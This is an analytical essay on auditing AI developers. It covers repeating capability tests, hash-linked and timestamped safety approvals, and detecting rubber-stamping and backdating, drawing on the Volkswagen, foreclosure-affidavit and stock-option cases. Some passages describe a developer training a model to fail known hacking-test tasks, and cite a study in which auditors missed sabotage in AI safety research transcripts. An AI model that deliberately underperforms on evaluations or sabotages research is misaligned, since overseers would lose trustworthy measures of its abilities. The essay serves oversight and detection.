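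Scores varied much more in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), where 23 runs of the same 95 tasks gave results from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of that variation arose because a language model wrote new marking criteria for every run. On a test that noisy, two identical runs would differ by 19 points or more about 1 time in 80. The tester should therefore do the exact repeat at least three times before starting the stronger test, and use fixed marking criteria wherever possible.

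Looking at which tasks changed also helps. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. If Developer A's model failed a task in all three exact repeats and then solved it in every run of the stronger test, the change is unlikely to be due to luck.

### Repeating individual answers

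Even when a model's random choices are fixed, its answers can change with the type of chip it runs on. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives two other causes, the number of chips and how many requests the machine handles at once. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that test scores also vary with the software that runs the model, and that earlier work had not documented this.

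One solution is to make the calculation independent of how many requests the machine is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, used this method to get identical answers from a small model 1,000 times in a row, but throughput fell by about 61.5%.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) avoids that tradeoff. It found that common software for running models already gives repeatable results, with some exceptions, if the tester knows enough about the original set-up. The tester doesn't need the same chips, since the researchers imitated the arithmetic of several types of Nvidia chip in software.

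A test entry should therefore record the type and number of chips, the software version, the number format, how requests were grouped and the random seeds. The tester could then take a few answers from the log, give the model the same inputs (including whatever its tools returned at the time) and check whether it produces the same text. This could expose an invented transcript even if the overall score was plausible. Without these details, the tester can still compare scores.

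### Choosing the tests and protecting the weights

The auditor should choose which tests to repeat. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, rather than only validating approaches the company has selected. The auditor should repeat any test used to approve a developer's most capable model, and pick others at random, because a developer can guess which tests an auditor would otherwise choose. If five of the 60 tests that Developer A completed in a quarter had false scores, a random sample of 12 would include at least one of them 69% of the time. Cankaya argues that random sampling works well against a cheat who needs to stay hidden, because a single discovery is enough to expose the cheating.

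Developer A should learn of the choice only after its log entries are final, and preferably on the day the tester arrives. Once the entries are final, it can't alter the model without changing the hash, but with a month's notice it could adjust the test machines or get rid of an unfavorable checkpoint. American car makers must supply production vehicles for testing when the EPA asks. A logging rule could likewise require a developer to produce any logged checkpoint within two days, and count a missing one as a failed test.

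The tester's effort also needs a limit, because keeping only the best of many runs would exaggerate the model's ability, as it does on a leaderboard. The tester should compare methods on practice tasks, file a protocol for the best one, and then run that method a fixed number of times on the scored tasks, within a budget a real attacker could plausibly have.

The weights can stay in the developer's building, on machines that the tester controls and that aren't connected to the company's network. The tester brings the tasks, hashes the weights in memory and leaves with the results. Training the model further requires more access than a customer has, so the rule must explicitly grant that access and require the tester to log and then delete any new version. Outside evaluators who already work inside the company could do all this, as long as the developer doesn't choose their tests.

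### Cost and contaminated tasks

If Developer A's hacking test has 100 tasks instead of the earlier 200, one run at 100 attempts per task uses 4,000 chip-hours. Three exact repeats would use 12,000, and a stronger test with five times the original computing would use 20,000. Doing both for 12 tests in a quarter would use 384,000 chip-hours, or 0.18% of Developer A's capacity.

Skilled staff may be the larger expense, because finding a better way to test a model takes time. But outside testing can cost little compared with the scale of the violations it uncovers. The award for the road tests was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and that about 590,000 vehicles in the United States were affected.

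Test tasks become less useful once a developer has seen them. In most AI tests, the worry is that a model has practised on the answers and scores too high, but a developer that wants a low score on a hacking test could train its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks. Repeating the same tasks would then give the same low score, much as the official emissions test kept giving low readings for Volkswagen's cars.

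To guard against this, the test's owner can write 200 tasks at the start, divide them at random and lock one half away until the stronger test. Random division makes the two halves about equally hard, so the auditor can use the first formula above to compare the scores. The tester should run both halves with the same settings. If the model does much better on the locked half, it may have learned to fail the tasks the developer knew about.

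The tester should also assume that the developer could recover any tasks run in its own building. If the auditor can't rule that out, the tasks' owner should not reuse them to test later models.

### Why reading the records isn't enough

A developer might reasonably offer its complete records instead, which would cost less and keep outsiders away from the weights. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how much auditors can learn from such records. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits of these 22 records. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, the full code and results, a log of file changes and commands, and help from AI systems.

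The auditors rated how likely each record was to contain sabotage. They rated a sabotaged record higher than an honest one about 59% of the time, with a 95% interval of 37% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so they may have done no better than guessing. At one cut-off, they would have flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified the method of sabotage in only 17% of the cases where they could have done so.

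Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best AI auditors in the study, reached 73% on the first measure and 32% on the second, though the sample was too small to establish that it was better than the human auditors. Pooling several reports on the same record also revealed more of the sabotage. An auditor who has to rely on records should have more than one reader examine them, including an AI system.

All the sabotage came from one researcher who already knew the honest results, and another saboteur might have been easier to catch. The auditors could also rerun code and try new experiments, so the study doesn't compare reading records with repeating tests. It does show that people can miss flaws even when they have very full records. A stronger test avoids part of that difficulty because the tester doesn't have to find the flaw in the original. If the model solves 31 tasks in the new test, the auditor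 knows that the original result of 12 was too low, even if nobody can yet explain why.

### From a gap to a finding

A gap shows that a recorded score was too low, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. Testing methods improve, so a tester in November may have tools that nobody had in March. The outside testers may also be better at the work.

The fair comparison is with what the developer promised and what it could have done at the time. The dated protocol records the promise. The developer's own products, advertised scores and code history show its best methods on that date. The tester should therefore run the stronger test first with those methods and then with the best ones available now. Here are two possible sets of results for Developer A, in tasks solved out of 100:

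| Test | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the log | 12 | 12 |
| Exact repeat | 13 | 13 |
| Developer A's best methods at the time | 27 | 14 |
| The tester's best methods now | 31 | 31 |

In the first case, most of the gap comes from methods that Developer A already had and didn't use. The difference between 12 and 27 is about 2.7 standard errors, so the auditor should ask who chose the weaker settings and when. If Developer A promised in the protocol to use its best methods, it has broken that promise.

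The second case gives no reason to blame Developer A, because its own methods would have added almost nothing. But the model can still solve 31 tasks, well over the pass mark of 20, so somebody needs to reconsider its approval. The rule should keep that decision separate from any penalty, or developers will contest every new result as if it were an accusation.

A failed exact repeat is more serious, but it can also have an innocent cause. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware error or a fault in the checking software. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, companies can cheat with little risk, but if they treat every one as cheating, false alarms will make the system unworkable. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual level of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end when the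 cause is identified. Brundage and colleagues would also give the company a formal chance to correct factual errors, without letting it influence the conclusions.

Volkswagen gave the innocent explanations for more than a year. A timeline in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on “Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations”* (2015) starts with the university's study in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions", and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software fix. CARB tested the repaired cars the following spring and summer and found little improvement. In August 2015, the regulators refused to certify the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the emissions. The company admitted the truth on 3 September.

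Horn testified that the staff who applied for the certificates had probably been unaware of the software. An employee at Developer A could likewise sign a false test entry believing it to be true. An auditor can't expect to learn from test scores whether the employee knew, but a regulator can refuse to let the developer release its next model until it explains the gap.

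## Tying each approval to the evidence it cites

A valid signature on an approval proves only that somebody used the signer's key on a particular text.

Suppose Developer A's log contains the entry "Approved for release, head of safety, day 58". The head of safety may have signed before the tests finished, she may have signed a general form that named no model, or her assistant may have signed with her key. The entry would look the same in all three cases, and every signature and hash would pass the auditor's checks.

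### What the approval should contain

Here is an invented approval that would be much harder to sign early:

| Field | Approval 88 | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint 51b7 | Whether the serving system loaded these weights |
| Serving package | Hash 0d3a, covering filters, tools and standing instructions | Whether anyone changed the package later |
| Test results | Hash c20d, covering three complete tests (22, 25 and 19 tasks solved out of 200) | Whether the test software logged the same file |
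| Safety report | Hash 6f18 | Whether the report on file is the one she signed for |
| Protocol | Commitment 32 | Whether the results meet the pass mark of fewer than 40 tasks |
| Policy | Release policy 4.1, hash 77e3 | Which requirements applied that day |
| Decision | Release to paying customers | Whether anyone else is using the model |
| Conditions | The hacking filter stays on; the approval lapses after 90 days or if the model or package changes | Whether the developer kept to them |
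| Signer | Head of safety, as release approver under policy 4.1 | Whether the policy gave her that authority |
| Reasons | A few sentences in her own words | Whether they fit this model |

Nobody can know a file's hash before the file exists, so if the signed text contains c20d, the hash of the results file, the approver must have signed after that file was created.

Someone could still have invented the results file before the test, so the auditor should check that its hash, c20d, matches the one the test software logged when it saved the results. The approval needs the hash of these raw results as well as the report's, because a report's author can leave things out.

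In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose keeping human decisions in the same log as training runs, tests and deployments. They separate approvals from waivers, which permit a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose, and from attestations, which are statements such as "the evaluation is complete". Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the models or data it applies to, any limits and the supporting documents. An auditor can then see whether a deployment came before its approval. Without a separate label for waivers, permission to release a model despite a missing test could look like an ordinary approval.

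Their format makes signatures optional and doesn't require references to supporting documents to be hashes. If an entry cites only a report's title or ticket number, someone can replace the report without changing the entry. A logging rule should require a signature on each entry and a hash of each document it cites.

Software companies already link records in this way. In in-toto, an open framework for securing software production, a project's owner signs a list of the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files, and a program checks that each step's output matches the next step's input. Developer A could do the same for training, testing, approval and serving. The third level of SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, requires the build service to sign the record of how it made the software with a key that the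 engineers' build scripts can't reach. Developer A's test software should likewise sign results with a key that its testers can't use.

### When someone revises the report

Suppose an analyst finds on day 59 that 40 crashed attempts in the second test were recorded as failures, although the protocol required rerunning them. The reruns raise that test's score from 25 to 28. The corrected report has a new hash, so approval 88 doesn't cover it.

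The developer should keep both versions and ask the head of safety to sign a new approval, number 89, that names the old one and explains the change. The scores are still below 40, so she may reach the same decision, but the release should wait until she signs. For a spelling correction, the rule could let the old approval stand for a few days if no number, condition or conclusion has changed.

To find unreported revisions, the auditor hashes the report on file and compares the result with the hash in the approval. A mismatch could mean that someone removed a warning the approver had accepted, or added bad news she never had to consider.

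### Approving one particular release

Zhao and colleagues use their example of an email-sending agent to show why an approval must identify the act it permits. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email that has an attachment. Each approval must state the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a separate server records it.

The server recorded an approval for one email at 10:02:11. Four seconds later, the mail gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient, so that email complied with the policy. For another email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the server had no record of an approval. If the server's log was complete, that email broke the policy.

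The proof about missing log entries also applies to approvals. Records can support the claim that a person approved every action only if independent writers recorded each approval together with the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient.

For a model release, the important details are the weights, the serving package, the permitted users and the dates. Before loading any weights, the serving system should obtain a current approval that names the weights' hash from a separate approval service. Another team could run that service, though an outside party would be better. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend checking an approval at the gateway before an email goes out.

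One approval can cover several closely related acts. Zhao and colleagues warn that people asked to confirm every action separately may come to trust the system too readily, and would allow a single approval for a defined batch. Developer A could approve a checkpoint and three compressed copies together if the approval listed all four hashes.

The proof assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. That assumption fails if the head of safety lends her key. A physical key that needs her fingerprint would make lending harder, but she could still press it whenever her assistant asked.

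### Showing when someone signed

The evidence hashes put the signature after the evidence, but they don't give its clock time. Two further steps can do that. The signer includes a random value that nobody could have predicted, and an outside party timestamps the approval after she signs it. In this invented example, all but the last event happen on day 58:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:42:00 | The test software saves the results and logs hash c20d |
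| 17:10:00 | A public service issues the random value e41c |
| 17:10:40 | The head of safety signs approval 88, which includes c20d and e41c |
| 17:12:05 | An outside party receives the hash of the signed approval and issues a dated receipt |
| 09:00:00, day 60 | The serving system loads checkpoint 51b7 |

She can't have signed before 17:10:00, because nobody knew e41c until then, or after 17:12:05, because the outside party had the hash of the signed approval by then. The auditor therefore knows when she signed to within 125 seconds, without relying on Developer A's clock.

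Both steps are necessary. Without the random value, she could sign on day 50 and wait until day 58 to request the timestamp. The evidence hash would also prevent this, unless someone had written the results file in advance. Without the timestamp, she could sign on day 62, copy the random value e41c from the public archive and write "day 58" on the approval.

The timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the text. If the outside party stamped only the unsigned text, the approver could sign it a week later. The rule should also set a maximum gap between the random value and the timestamp, perhaps ten minutes, and require an explanation for any longer gap.

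Suitable services already exist. NIST, the American standards agency, has run a public service that issues a new random value every minute, and commercial timestamping services need only a document's hash. For older approvals that lack a random value and a timestamp, an auditor may have to look for suspicious patterns in the dates.

### The mortgage affidavits of 2010

Even if an auditor knows to the minute when someone signed an approval, the signer may not have read any of the evidence it cites. After the financial crisis, American banks repossessed homes using large numbers of documents that the signers had not read.

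In 23 states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to foreclose on a home. One of its employees would usually sign an affidavit swearing that the borrower was behind on the loan and that the signer had personal knowledge of the facts. The signer had to swear to it in front of a notary, whose job was to verify the signer's identity.

Jeffrey Stephan led a team that prepared these documents at GMAC Mortgage. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and might have signed 10,000 the previous December. He checked the borrower's name, the main figures and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph or look at the attached documents, and his staff took the papers to a notary after he had signed. He did compare some figures with the company's computer system, so the ABA Journal's report that he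 never read the paperwork is slightly overstated.

He was not unusual. The inspector general of the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) examined five large mortgage companies. HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found that signers at these companies routinely swore to facts they had not checked. Its separate *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) and American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* give other examples of how much some people signed:

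| Signer or notary | Documents | Time for each, in an eight-hour day with no other work |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan at GMAC | About 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| One Bank of America official, summer 2010 | About 8,800 a month | About 70 seconds |
| Some Wells Fargo signers | Up to 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| Some Wells Fargo notaries | Up to 1,000 a day | 29 seconds |

Wells Fargo's signing schedule alone should have worried an auditor. In March 2008, a manager emailed signers to ask that they finish each day's documents by noon, and suggested setting aside 30 minutes for them. The notaries were to receive the documents at 12:30, after the signing they were supposed to witness. Some notaries lent out their stamps or notarized documents that nobody had signed.

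The bank had also given some signers the title "vice president of loan documentation" just so they could sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. An auditor should therefore check the authority and training of an AI developer's approvers, as well as their job titles.

Hashes would not have prevented any of this, because software could have put the hash of the borrower's account record into every affidavit while the signers still signed 600 a day. But hashes, with copies of the records they identified, would have helped people check the affidavits later. JPMorgan Chase could produce evidence for the debts in only four of 36 affidavits, and three of those four were wrong. Its software had changed the account histories so that the records needed to check the affidavits showed zero. A logging rule should require developers to keep a copy of every file an approval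 cites, because a link to a live database may later lead to different figures.

### Testing for rubber-stamping

An auditor can compare the time a signer had with the time the reading would take:

reading time needed = number of approvals × time a competent reader needs for each.

If the head of safety signed 12 approvals on day 58, each citing a different 40-page report, reading the reports at two minutes a page would take 16 hours. If her calendar shows three free hours that week, she can't have read them all herself.

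The best way to estimate the reading time is to have a qualified person do the work properly. A manager at Wells Fargo tried this to show that she needed more staff. She and her team planned to spend two weeks reading and checking affidavits before signing them, but within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to stop.

The comparison also needs a full count of signatures, so Developer A should log every use of an approval key. Citigroup could not track how many foreclosure documents its staff signed, according to Common Dreams' *HUD Report* (2012). Bank of America's shipping log showed one manager signing 67,908 documents in two years, or about 136 per working day, according to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*. A signer there said that she spent one and a half to two hours a day signing, at two to three minutes per document, which is enough time for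 30 to 60 documents. The signer and the manager may have been different people, but an auditor could compare any signer's account with the log in the same way.

Some other signs are also worth checking:

| Sign | Test | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She signed minutes after receiving the final report | Compare the times of the results, report and signature | She had followed the tests for weeks |
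| She never refused a request | Count refusals, requests for more evidence and added conditions | Staff withdrew weak requests before she received them |
| Her reasons are always the same | Compare the text of many approvals | The changes were routine |
| She approved a report with an obvious error | Plant a false report that can't lead to a real release | She had one careless day |

A single planted error is a weak test of whether someone is reading carefully. If a careful reader notices such errors 80% of the time, she will miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time, so three misses in a row would be good evidence that she isn't.

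Refusal counts also need careful interpretation. If one request in 20 deserved refusal, 100 requests in a row would all deserve approval only about 0.6% of the time, but the auditor doesn't know the true proportion. The auditor may learn more by interviewing the signer and asking her to say, without her notes, which piece of evidence was weakest and what would have changed her mind.

Approvers also have to rely on other people, because nobody can read every transcript from a large model's tests. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes a Chase employee who took this too far, testifying that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". To avoid this, each reviewer should sign for the transcripts they read, and the final approval should cite those signatures.

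The developer's internal audit may miss a problem. According to Federal Reserve testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011, mortgage companies' internal audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses. The outside auditor should therefore run these tests independently.

### Understanding and freedom to refuse

Hashes and reading-time tests cannot show that a signer understood the evidence, and Zhao and colleagues say that records in general cannot show this. They also note that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' limits and stay alert to the risk of trusting them too much. A record that someone clicked "confirm" is not evidence that they can do either.

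It is also hard to tell whether she was free to refuse. Signers at Wells Fargo told managers that they couldn't handle the workload, and several objected to swearing to facts they hadn't checked. The bank responded by allowing one or two days for the documents instead of five to seven. A Bank of America notary said the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and judged him on whether he met it.

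A logging rule could remove some of this pressure by forbidding bonuses that depend on an approver meeting a launch date, just as the five companies' settlement with the government banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. The rule should also require the developer to log refusals and changes of approver. If one person refuses on Monday and a newly appointed approver signs on Tuesday, the auditor should interview both.

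### Allegations of conclusions written before the evidence

Delve is a start-up that sells software for passing security audits. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's security controls. In March 2026, DeepDelver, a group of anonymous former customers, accused the company in *Delve* of generating the tests and conclusions itself and relying on audit firms that rubber-stamped them. According to a summary by Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that draft reports contained conclusions before customers had submitted any evidence, and that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical apart from details such as the customer's name and logo.

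These claims are unproven, and Delve denies them. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying "We have never signed an audit report". Delve says independent auditors review the evidence and issue the reports. It also blamed a cyberattack and misrepresentation of its internal data. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive had earlier confirmed a leak but told customers that their reports were still valid.

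Near-identical wording is weak evidence on its own, since auditors use templates and many small companies buy similar software. The order of events would be more informative. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises customers to treat a control as unproven if someone wrote the conclusion before testing finished, and to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and ran their own tests.

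An auditor can apply that advice to Developer A by comparing the first draft of each safety report with the test log. Staff may reasonably write the introduction and methods early. But if a draft from day 52 says "the model passed all three tests" and the third test ended on day 57, the auditor should ask what that sentence was based on, even if the head of safety signed the final report on day 58.

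## Finding backdated approvals from their timing

Backdating a document means giving it a date earlier than the signature or decision it records. An auditor can look for backdating by checking whether the dates across many approvals are too convenient, even if no outside timestamp or public random value shows when someone signed each one. Financial economists did this with American executives' stock options and estimated that more than a quarter of the companies they studied had manipulated grants.

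### Why a low-priced date was worth money

A stock option lets an executive buy a share later at a fixed exercise price. Boards usually set that price at the market price on the day of the grant:

profit = number of options × (share price when used − exercise price)

*The Perfect Payday* (Forelle and Bandler, 2006), a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the example of an executive who receives 100,000 options dated on a day when the shares cost $30. If the executive exercises them when the shares cost $50, the profit is $2 million. Moving the date back a month, to a day when the shares cost $20, raises the profit to $3 million.

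A board could have granted the options at $20 openly, but the company would have had to record the discount as an expense and might have lost a tax deduction. A false date gave the executive the discount and hid it from shareholders. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) describes a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, against the software company Peregrine Systems. The SEC alleged that an administrator looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. Peregrine allegedly understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result.

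Outsiders had no way to check a grant's date at the time. Until August 2002, an executive could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the SEC, so a January grant could go unreported for more than a year. In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) adds that the signed agreements were private and that companies' option plans didn't specifically forbid a grant date earlier than the decision to make the grant. In one case the SEC was examining, lawyers told Forelle and Bandler that directors had apparently approved paperwork with the date left blank, or that somebody had altered the date later.

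### From lucky timing to false dates

*Good Timing* (Yermack, 1996) studied 620 stock option awards to the chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 1994. The companies' shares beat the market by more than 2% on average over the 50 trading days after an award. Yermack concluded that chief executives were receiving options shortly before good news, which could have happened even if every award date was genuine.

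Lie found that prices also fell before the awards. He calculated each share's abnormal return, which is the difference between its actual return and the return that wider market movements would predict. For awards that didn't come at the same time every year, the abnormal return averaged about −3% over the 30 trading days before the award, about 2% over the ten days after it, and almost 2% more over the following 20. The typical award was therefore dated near the bottom of a dip, which is much easier to identify afterwards than on the day.

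Lie also found that the part of share returns that came from the market as a whole was unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. An executive may know next month's sales figures but is unlikely to know what the whole stock market will do. Lie concluded that, unless executives were extraordinarily good at forecasting the market, companies had set at least some of the award dates retroactively.

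From 29 August 2002, executives had to report a grant within two business days, which made a better test possible. The price pattern should have weakened under the new deadline if companies had been choosing old dates, but not if executives had been timing grants to come before good news. Heron and Lie found that, at larger companies, the average abnormal return on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%, a drop of almost 80%.

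They then sorted the grants made under the new rule by how long the executive took to report them:

| Reported after the grant date | Grants | Abnormal return over the month up to the grant | Abnormal return over the 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | 0.27% |
| Two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | 1.85% |
| Three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | 2.57% |
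| More than three trading days | 663 | −3.14% | 7.31% |

The figures in the first row are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Late-reported grants from the same years still had a strong pattern, which greater caution among executives after Enron's collapse would not explain. When executives reported on the second day, shares also rose by 0.26% on the third, which doesn't fit backdating because the SEC had already received the date. Heron and Lie suggest that investors bought shares when they learned of the grant, although trading volume that day was not noticeably higher.

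### Estimating how many dates were false

In a later study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, compared each share's return over the 20 trading days after a grant with its return over the 20 days before. With honest dates, the later return should be the worse one about half the time. If a share p of grants is manipulated, and the later return is always better for those, the share q with a worse later return is

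q = (1 − p) / 2, so p = 1 − 2q.

The later return was worse for about 43% of the 39,888 grants in the sample, which implies that companies had manipulated about 13.6% of them.

Heron and Lie estimated that 23.0% of unscheduled grants priced at the market were manipulated before the two-day rule and 10.0% afterwards. Under the new rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late. They also estimated that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies had manipulated grants at some point between 1996 and 2005.

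"Manipulated" covers more than "backdated", because the method would also count an honestly dated grant made just before good news. But the estimate was only 0.3% for grants reported within one day, which left almost no time for backdating, so other kinds of timing probably contributed little to the total.

### The odds for one executive

These methods detect a pattern of backdating across thousands of grants, but Lie warned that his method might be useless for identifying the companies responsible. An investigation of one company would naturally start with the chance that its grant dates were so favourable by luck.

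Suppose a company makes one grant a year for six years. Each falls in a month with 21 trading days and has the date of that month's lowest share price. If every trading day in the month were equally likely, the chance of this would be

(1/21)^6 = 1/85,766,121,

or about 1 in 86 million.

In a more elaborate version, Forelle and Bandler ranked every trading day in a year by how much the company's shares rose over the next 20 trading days, then calculated how likely an executive's grants were to fall on such high-ranking days by chance. All six grants to Jeffrey Rich of Affiliated Computer Services came on days ranked in the top four of about 252.

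| Executive | Company | Odds of the pattern arising by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Rich | Affiliated Computer Services | 1 in 300 billion |
| Louis Tomasetta | Vitesse Semiconductor | 1 in 26 billion |
| Kobi Alexander | Comverse Technology | 1 in 6 billion |
| William McGuire | UnitedHealth | 1 in 200 million, or less likely |
| Robert Therrien | Brooks Automation | 1 in 9 million |

Rich denied any backdating and credited "blind luck". His company's spokeswoman said that it had granted options when the share price dipped. If such a policy gave a company a one-in-four chance of hitting the month's lowest price with each grant, the chance of hitting it six times in a row would be 1 in 4,096 instead of 1 in 86 million.

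Economists at the consultancy NERA, including Comolli and Jovanovic, made this objection to the Journal's figures because companies don't normally choose grant dates at random. *Just Lucky?* proposes its own test for individual companies and also reports a flaw in the Journal's method. Yermack reviewed that method for the newspaper and considered it a reasonable way to find suspicious patterns, but cautioned against treating the odds as precise.

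### Honest dates that look suspicious

A search of enough companies will find some whose grants were well timed by chance. Three grants in a row would all fall on the month's lowest price by chance 1 time in 9,261. Among 7,774 honest companies with three grants each, there is a 57% chance that at least one would have this record. Six in a row would still be remarkable, since the chance of finding one such company among the 7,774 is about 1 in 11,000.

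This affects how to interpret a University of Houston study that screened more than 4,000 companies. The study labelled 141 of them "high probability backdating", according to Akin Gump's *Stock Option Backdating* (2009). Maslon's *Back to the Future New Options Backdating Study* (2009) reports that only about a third of the flagged companies had ever disclosed evidence of backdating. The others may have backdated options without being caught, or some may have had lucky timing.

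A company that fixes its grant date in advance can't pick a better one later, so researchers analyse scheduled grants separately. They have to define "scheduled" strictly. When earlier researchers counted any grant within a week of the previous year's date, a price pattern remained, perhaps because a two-week window gives companies many dates to choose from. Lie found that the pattern disappeared when he counted only grants within one day of the anniversary.

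Executives can profit from the timing of an option grant even when its date is genuine and scheduled, if they control when company news comes out. They can publish bad news before the grant and hold good news until afterwards. The share price would then fall and rise much as it does around a backdated grant.

### What the documents added

The odds were most useful for deciding whose records to read. Brooks Automation gave Therrien options dated 31 May 2000, the day its shares fell more than 20%, and the shares rose more than 30% the next day. On 7 June, Therrien signed a report to the SEC that listed other option transactions from 31 May but not this grant, which first appeared in a report in August. The omission is stronger evidence of backdating than the odds, because the June report was written at the time and should have listed the grant. Forelle and Bandler got no reply from Therrien,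 and the company's finance chief said that nobody there could explain the timing.

Comverse first told the Journal that all its grants had followed the law. A week later, its board began reviewing the grant dates, and the company soon said it expected to restate its past results. Mercury Interactive found 49 cases where the reported date differed from the apparent date of the award. Its chief executive and two others resigned, and the company also said it would restate its results. By March 2007, according to a count that Heron and Lie cite, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation.

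Criminal cases were harder to finish. The D&O Diary's *What Options Backdating Again* (2009) reports that an appeals court reversed the conviction of Gregory Reyes, Brocade's former chief executive, and ordered a retrial. A second jury convicted him in 2010.

### A yardstick for safety approvals

The economists could use daily share prices, which companies could not change afterwards, and everyone knew which dates an executive would want. An auditor of AI developers has no equivalent of the share price to compare with the dates of safety approvals.

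A developer still has a reason to prefer some dates to others. If the rule requires approval before release, a company that released a model on Monday and approved it on Wednesday will want the approval to say Monday or earlier. The temptation is greatest when the tests finished late, because that leaves little or no time for an honest approval. An auditor can look for it in four records:

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
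|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the outside log | The approval existed by this time | Someone may have signed it honestly and forgotten to send it |
| Completion of each test | When the approver could first have seen the full results | The developer usually runs the test software |
| Release of the model | The deadline that the approval had to meet | Outsiders may not see a release to staff |
| Entry to and exit from buildings | Whether the signer was near a key kept on site | People follow colleagues through doors without using a badge |

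The order of entries in the developer's own log can also help identify backdated approvals. If an approval dated day 50 comes after an entry for a test that began on day 55, someone added the approval to the log on day 55 or later, even if they signed it earlier.

### Six late approvals out of 40

In this invented case, Developer A approved 40 releases over two years, counting updates and releases to its own staff. Its rule requires each approval to reach an outside log within one business day of signing. Six arrived several days late. The auditor separates the releases whose tests finished in good time from those whose tests finished less than 24 hours before release, or after it:

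| | Approval on time | Approval late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished in good time | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tests finished late | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

If late filing had nothing to do with late testing, the six late approvals would be a random selection from the 40. The chance that all six would come from the ten releases with late tests is

(10/40) × (9/39) × (8/38) × (7/37) × (6/36) × (5/35) ≈ 1/18,000.

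The result would be weaker if one of the six had belonged to the other group. At least five of the six would fall among the ten releases by chance in about one in 490 audits of this kind, and at least four would in about one in 39.

The auditor should decide what to compare and what counts as "late" before looking at the data. They should also check that the six delays were separate events. If a week-long failure of the connection to the outside log delayed all six approvals, the calculation would be meaningless.

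Even a sound calculation only rules out luck. Staff who are rushing to finish tests may also forget to file an approval they signed on time, so the auditor has to examine each case. These are three of the six:

| | Approval A | Approval B | Approval C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time on the approval | Monday, 16:00 | Tuesday, 18:00 | Thursday, 15:00 |
| Last test finished | Tuesday, 11:00 | Tuesday, 14:00 | Thursday, 12:00 |
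| Model released | Monday, 20:00 | Wednesday, 09:00 | Friday, 09:00 |
| Reached the outside log | Friday | The next Monday | The next Wednesday |
| Other evidence | It cites Tuesday's results | The signer's badge did not open the room where she keeps her key on Tuesday | An outside tester received the signed file on Thursday at 15:20 |

Approval A is dated Monday but cites Tuesday's results, so its date is false. Approval B needs an interview, because the signer may have followed a colleague into the room, somebody else may have used her key, or she may have signed on another day. Approval C was late but not backdated. Developer A broke the filing rule in all three cases, but only Approval A is proof of backdating.

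### Making lateness count

A filing deadline limits how far back anyone can move a date without missing the deadline. When executives could report a grant months later, they had months of share prices to choose from, and a long delay was normal. The two-day rule left them very few dates to choose from and made a long delay suspicious.

But late filing is weak evidence on its own. Heron and Lie estimated that manipulation was nearly three times as common among grants reported late as among those reported on time, but that about four in five grants reported late were not manipulated. An auditor should read the records behind every late approval and expect many of the delays to have ordinary causes.

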